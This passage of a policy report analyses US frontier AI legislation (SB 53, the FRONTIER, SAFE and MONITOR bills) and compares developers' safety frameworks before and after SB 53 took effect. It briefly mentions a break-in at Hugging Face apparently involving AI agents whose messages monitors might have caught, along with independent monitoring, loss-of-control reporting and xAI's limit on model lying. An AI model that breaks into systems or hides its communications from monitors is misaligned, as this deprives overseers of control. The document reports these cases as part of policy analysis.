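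The proposed laws would require independent organisations to evaluate the models. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked for much the same at one company.

Requiring a licence to release a model would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The monitors might have been more useful if they had seen the agents' messages in May and understood them.

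### Automated research and models in training

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a narrower requirement that companies make confidential quarterly disclosures about AI-automated research. California's summaries of internal-use risks don't have to cover this research. Anthropic's published judgements about its own pace cover part of it, but to spot a trend, officials would need the same measurements from every company each quarter.

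A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. CAISI would still depend on companies for most of the evidence, because the research happens on their computers.

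In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. This would settle whether a partly trained model counts as a frontier model, and would help with research models that a company never releases. The break-in would still not be reportable as a loss of control, because the injury condition would remain.

California's legislature had until August 31 to pass bills in 2026, and SB 53's original wording was still in force in early December. The next session opens on December 7.

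In September OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework that included evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. OpenAI's system cards would meet some of these requirements but not comparability, which depends on other companies running and reporting tests in the same way.

A company may support federal legislation without wanting a strict law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

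### Whether anyone can do the evaluations

Critics of these proposals doubt that there are enough evaluators or good enough tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law can require a company to test for severe risks, but someone still has to decide which risks are severe and which results are bad enough to act on.

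The Washington Examiner article treats the lack of tests as a reason to license private evaluators instead of paying CAISI to do the work. Under FRONTIER, which follows this approach, each licence applicant would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the Commerce Department would decide whether the plan was adequate. Evaluators could then try different methods, but two companies could pass quite different tests.

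Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes in its case for the FRONTIER bill that a very large developer could choose its evaluator. Companies might pick the most lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, and an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be strict.

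SAFE avoids the problem of companies choosing their own examiners, but it would need a much larger CAISI. The agency would have to keep permanent teams at several companies to test models before company staff used them, which would be far more work than the evaluations it has done so far.

FRONTIER also uses vague terms. It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, but evaluators would have to judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels" of protection. In the July text, that means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a model that helped both drug researchers and hackers, the evaluator would have to estimate the value of future medicines and the probability of a disastrous attack, neither of which test scores provide. The Commerce Department could issue more precise rules, but it would have only 180 days to write the first set.

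### How long the duties would take to start

Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest problem with SAFE. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in less than 18 months.

FRONTIER might not take effect much sooner than SAFE. If a bill with the July timetable became law on July 1, 2027, the rules for licensing evaluators would be due in late December 2027, and safety frameworks and audits by July 2028. Very large developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year of the first suitable evaluator being licensed. If that licence came as soon as the rules were due, the deadline would be late December 2028. Most of SAFE's measures would start in January 2029 if it became law on the same day.

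Some delay is hard to avoid because the government has to hire people and evaluators have to develop tests. Duties that need neither, such as incident reporting, could begin much sooner. Developers already know how to write incident reports, and the July text gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a way to receive them.

### Current practice and the new demands

The table covers the large American developers. "Done by none" means that no developer has publicly shown that it meets the full demand.

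| Demand | Proposal | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | FRONTIER, SAFE | **Already done.** SB 53 requires it |
| Publish risk assessments and results at release | FRONTIER | **Done by some.** OpenAI and Anthropic in detail, Google briefly |
| Send quarterly summaries of internal-use risks | FRONTIER | **Already required** in California, but the filings are secret |
| Report every loss of control within 72 hours | FRONTIER | **Done by none** |
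| Have an outsider audit compliance with the framework each year | FRONTIER | **Done by none.** Six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Give a licensed evaluator continuing access | FRONTIER | **Done by none.** METR has examined parts of Anthropic's monitoring |
| Let the government test models before release | SAFE | **Done by some,** under voluntary agreements |
| Let the government test models before internal use | SAFE | **Done by none.** OpenAI carries out its own review |
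| Accept government limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | **Done by none** |
| Obtain government approval before release | MONITOR | **Done by none.** OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 on request |
| Disclose AI-automated research every quarter | Americans for Responsible Innovation | **Done by none.** Anthropic publishes occasional assessments |
| Apply safety rules to models still in training | OpenAI's request to California | **Done by some.** OpenAI has internal rules for its research models |

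## Whether a legal duty changes what developers test and disclose

The largest American developers wrote safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them. A duty to publish such documents might therefore change little. It might also lead companies to disclose less, if their lawyers treat every sentence as a promise that a state can enforce.

### The argument that the laws only codify practice

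The case that SB 53 adds little has three premises:

1. **The companies it covers already test their models.** A California State Senate press release on the bill named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had voluntarily committed to safety testing.
2. **They already publish what they find.** When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it, the company wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed.
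3. **The law requires much the same things.** CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

Legislators' choices help explain why the law matches practice. According to CSIS, they added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote that Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because it replaced engineering mandates with disclosure.

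Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies must describe what they are doing but don't have to prove that it works, and adds that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment.

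The law clearly goes beyond what companies already did in some respects. Companies did not regularly produce anything like the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that it requires. Before the law, a company could also ignore its own framework without breaking any law written to prevent that. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* singled out the duty to follow published policies as an important difference from voluntary commitments.

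### Developers that lag and practices that lapse

The argument is strongest for developers that already published a lot. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards go well beyond the summaries California requires. The argument is weaker for xAI, which released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, and Google, which published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the launch. A large developer that did either today with a model above the threshold would probably break the law.

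SB 53 may have little effect on the developers that disclose least. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, which had the least information on record in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, are all based outside the United States. It is unclear whether any of them has trained a model above California's threshold.

In supporting the bill, Anthropic also warned that without a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Five months later, it loosened its own voluntary policy for a similar reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while its rivals did not.

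SB 53 did not prevent that change, because Anthropic had written a separate compliance document for the law. But the law does set a minimum, so Anthropic could not have withdrawn its compliance framework or released a new frontier model without summarising its risk assessments. This minimum has no visible effect while companies choose to publish more than it requires, but it limits how far they can cut back.

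SB 53's penalty for false statements partly overlaps with older laws, which the state could already use to pursue a company for misleading the public, as it did in its November lawsuit against OpenAI. SB 53 also gives the state more statements to check and makes it easier to act when a company breaks a promise it made sincerely.

All of this concerns disclosure. SB 53 prescribes no tests, and there is no clear public example of a developer adding a safety test because of it. The argument that the law adds little to testing is still largely unanswered.

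### The argument that liability reduces candour

The opposite worry is that the law makes disclosure worse. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and precise promises are the easiest to enforce, so the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. The public then learns less about what the company will test and what it will do with the results.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky makes the related argument that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out not to be good for safety, and make it harder to adapt. This objection applies to rigid promises of any kind, whether or not a court can enforce them. Stelling and colleagues see an advantage in detailed commitments over vaguer ones. When one company publishes detailed capability thresholds, for example, others find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical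 or premature.

A company can also have non-legal reasons to be less candid. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old voluntary policy created one, because declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold would have had serious consequences for the company. If so, a looser commitment might lead to franker reports, because the company would have less to lose by admitting what it found.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about risk but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer therefore has more reason to soften the framework's commitments than to hide a test score. If liability is making developers less candid, the effect should appear first in the frameworks.

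### Frameworks before and after January 2026

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. The table shows 11 of the 12 comparisons, omitting one between two xAI drafts that differed in only one important way.

| New version | Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
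| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **SB 53 takes effect** | | | |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
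| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Leaving aside additions, 78% of the important changes to companies' frameworks before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The share for both periods combined is 76%, or 60% without Anthropic's two large revisions. Companies were loosening their frameworks well before SB 53, and the law did not make this more common.

The frameworks did not generally get shorter either. Meta added 57 commitments to a framework that had 49, but also replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if protections reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind's 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

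Some individual changes fit the candour argument much better than the totals do. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. It now promises one at least every twelve months, and says in its list of changes that this is "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's Code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft has cut its commitment back to the legal minimum.

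Anthropic's security audits are a harder case. Its May 2025 policy described independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and periodic attacks by expert testers. The February 2026 policy left these out. The compliance framework contains only a looser statement that Anthropic regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. But SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the framework, so the state can enforce this vaguer commitment, though it probably could not have enforced the earlier, more precise one.

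xAI's numerical limit on lying survived the revision it published two days before SB 53 took effect. In June 2026, xAI replaced the limit with a general promise to judge whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable. The new wording uses the EU's term, which suggests that the company had European law in mind. But xAI had already faced criticism for releasing a model that exceeded the limit, and that alone would be a good reason to drop it.

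Companies also removed numbers before SB 53 became law. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed it, Google DeepMind dropped "2x" as its example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The timing doesn't completely rule out legal caution as a reason, because the EU's duties had begun in August. Those earlier duties also make January 2026 an imperfect dividing line for comparisons of this kind.

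SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but Zhu found no sign that the law has made changes easier to notice. Companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause because these figures cover only three revisions before the law and five after it. The figures exclude xAI because Zhu found no published account of any of its revisions. If xAI published no justification for its June 2026 changes, it may have broken SB 53.

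Across the whole period, companies were less likely to clearly announce that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published such a copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

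The study has other limits. Claude models did much of the coding, including for the framework of Anthropic, which makes them, and no second person checked it independently. The figures after January 2026 include nothing from OpenAI, because it did not change its Preparedness Framework and wrote a separate document for the law. That document is one of the most disputed, but it has no earlier version to compare it with.

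The evidence shows that the law has affected particular sentences, but is too limited to show whether companies would have promised more without it.

### System cards before and after January 2026

Zhu excluded system cards, and there seems to be no comparable study of them. The evidence from individual cards is mixed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes warning levels that reports from spring 2025 generally lacked, and Meta's report on Muse Spark is long. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is brief, but so was its first document on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

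More developers now report at least some safety tests. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, according to CSIS. In the institute's 2026 index, five of nine reported at least some tests. The two editions covered different sets of companies and may have applied different standards. Also, xAI published its model card for Grok 4.1 before SB 53 took effect.

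The models also became much more capable over the same period, which gave developers more to test and explain. Developers could therefore have written longer cards because of the models rather than the law. A fairer comparison would apply the STREAM criteria to new cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose 2025 reports Reed and colleagues have already scored. Three companies would still be a very small sample.

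Readers usually can't tell whether cautious wording, such as "we judge that the risk remains low", reflects legal advice or honest uncertainty. Anthropic, at least, did not regard detail as a legal danger in 2025, when it asked lawmakers in its endorsement of SB 53 to require more detail about tests and protections.

### Whether large developers gain from the rules

Another objection is that large companies support reporting rules because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models in training. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared works on AI control systems, told Fortune at the time that this could create a regulatory "moat". He thought new developers would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

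OpenAI made much the same point a year earlier, when it wrote to Newsom opposing state regulation: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued more broadly that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state, and that these costs outweigh the local benefits. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups.

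The objection is fairly weak as a criticism of SB 53 as it stands. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Lawfare notes, so start-ups avoid the most expensive ones. Companies just over the threshold are the most exposed. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.05% for a company with $10 billion.

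The rules could also favour one large company over another. A law that codifies what Anthropic already does requires little change from Anthropic, while a rival with less detailed documents has more work to do. Anthropic described this result as a "level playing field", though a rival might say it gives Anthropic an advantage. But if the extra disclosure is worth having, a company's commercial interest in it is a poor reason to reject it.

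The objection could become much stronger if lawmakers extended the duties. The federal FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of some companies with far less revenue than California's threshold. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also anticipates that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. OpenAI says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave Fortune no figure to estimate a smaller rival's burden from. Without such figures, nobody can say how much the duties would protect large developers from competition. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary.

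### What the public learns from confidential filings

Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks go to Cal OES in confidence, so the public learns nothing from them until the state publishes something. The public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from the two companies involved and would have learned nothing more from a confidential filing.

The complaint about secrecy is sound, but it doesn't apply to the frameworks and transparency reports, which companies must publish. Secret filings can also help the public indirectly if officials act on them. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES before recommending stricter AI rules. The filings may have influenced those recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell because the filings are secret.

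### What regulators need to use the reports

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to produce evidence for better decisions, but whether it does depends on whether officials can interpret what they receive.

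Regulators first have to know which developers must report, and experts disagree about that. CSIS cited estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above California's computing threshold, and concluded that in practice the law would cover just OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also stated that no current model reaches the threshold. Anthropic evidently expected the law to apply to it. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). If a regulator relies on companies to identify themselves, it may never notice one that doesn't.

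Singer and colleagues add that California must decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also needs enough information about serious incidents, and more organisations able to evaluate models independently. Sorting the reports requires people who can tell a harmless fault from an early sign of something worse, and the state has to compete with the companies it oversees for this small group of specialists. Cal OES has hired one of the report's writers, Michael Chen, but two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

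California has begun to address the shortage of evaluators. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

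Those changes would weaken both the argument that the law only codifies existing practice and the argument that it reduces candour. Developers would have to meet standards written by the state instead of their own. Their lawyers could soften only the company's account of how it had complied, so the state would need evaluators who could check that account.
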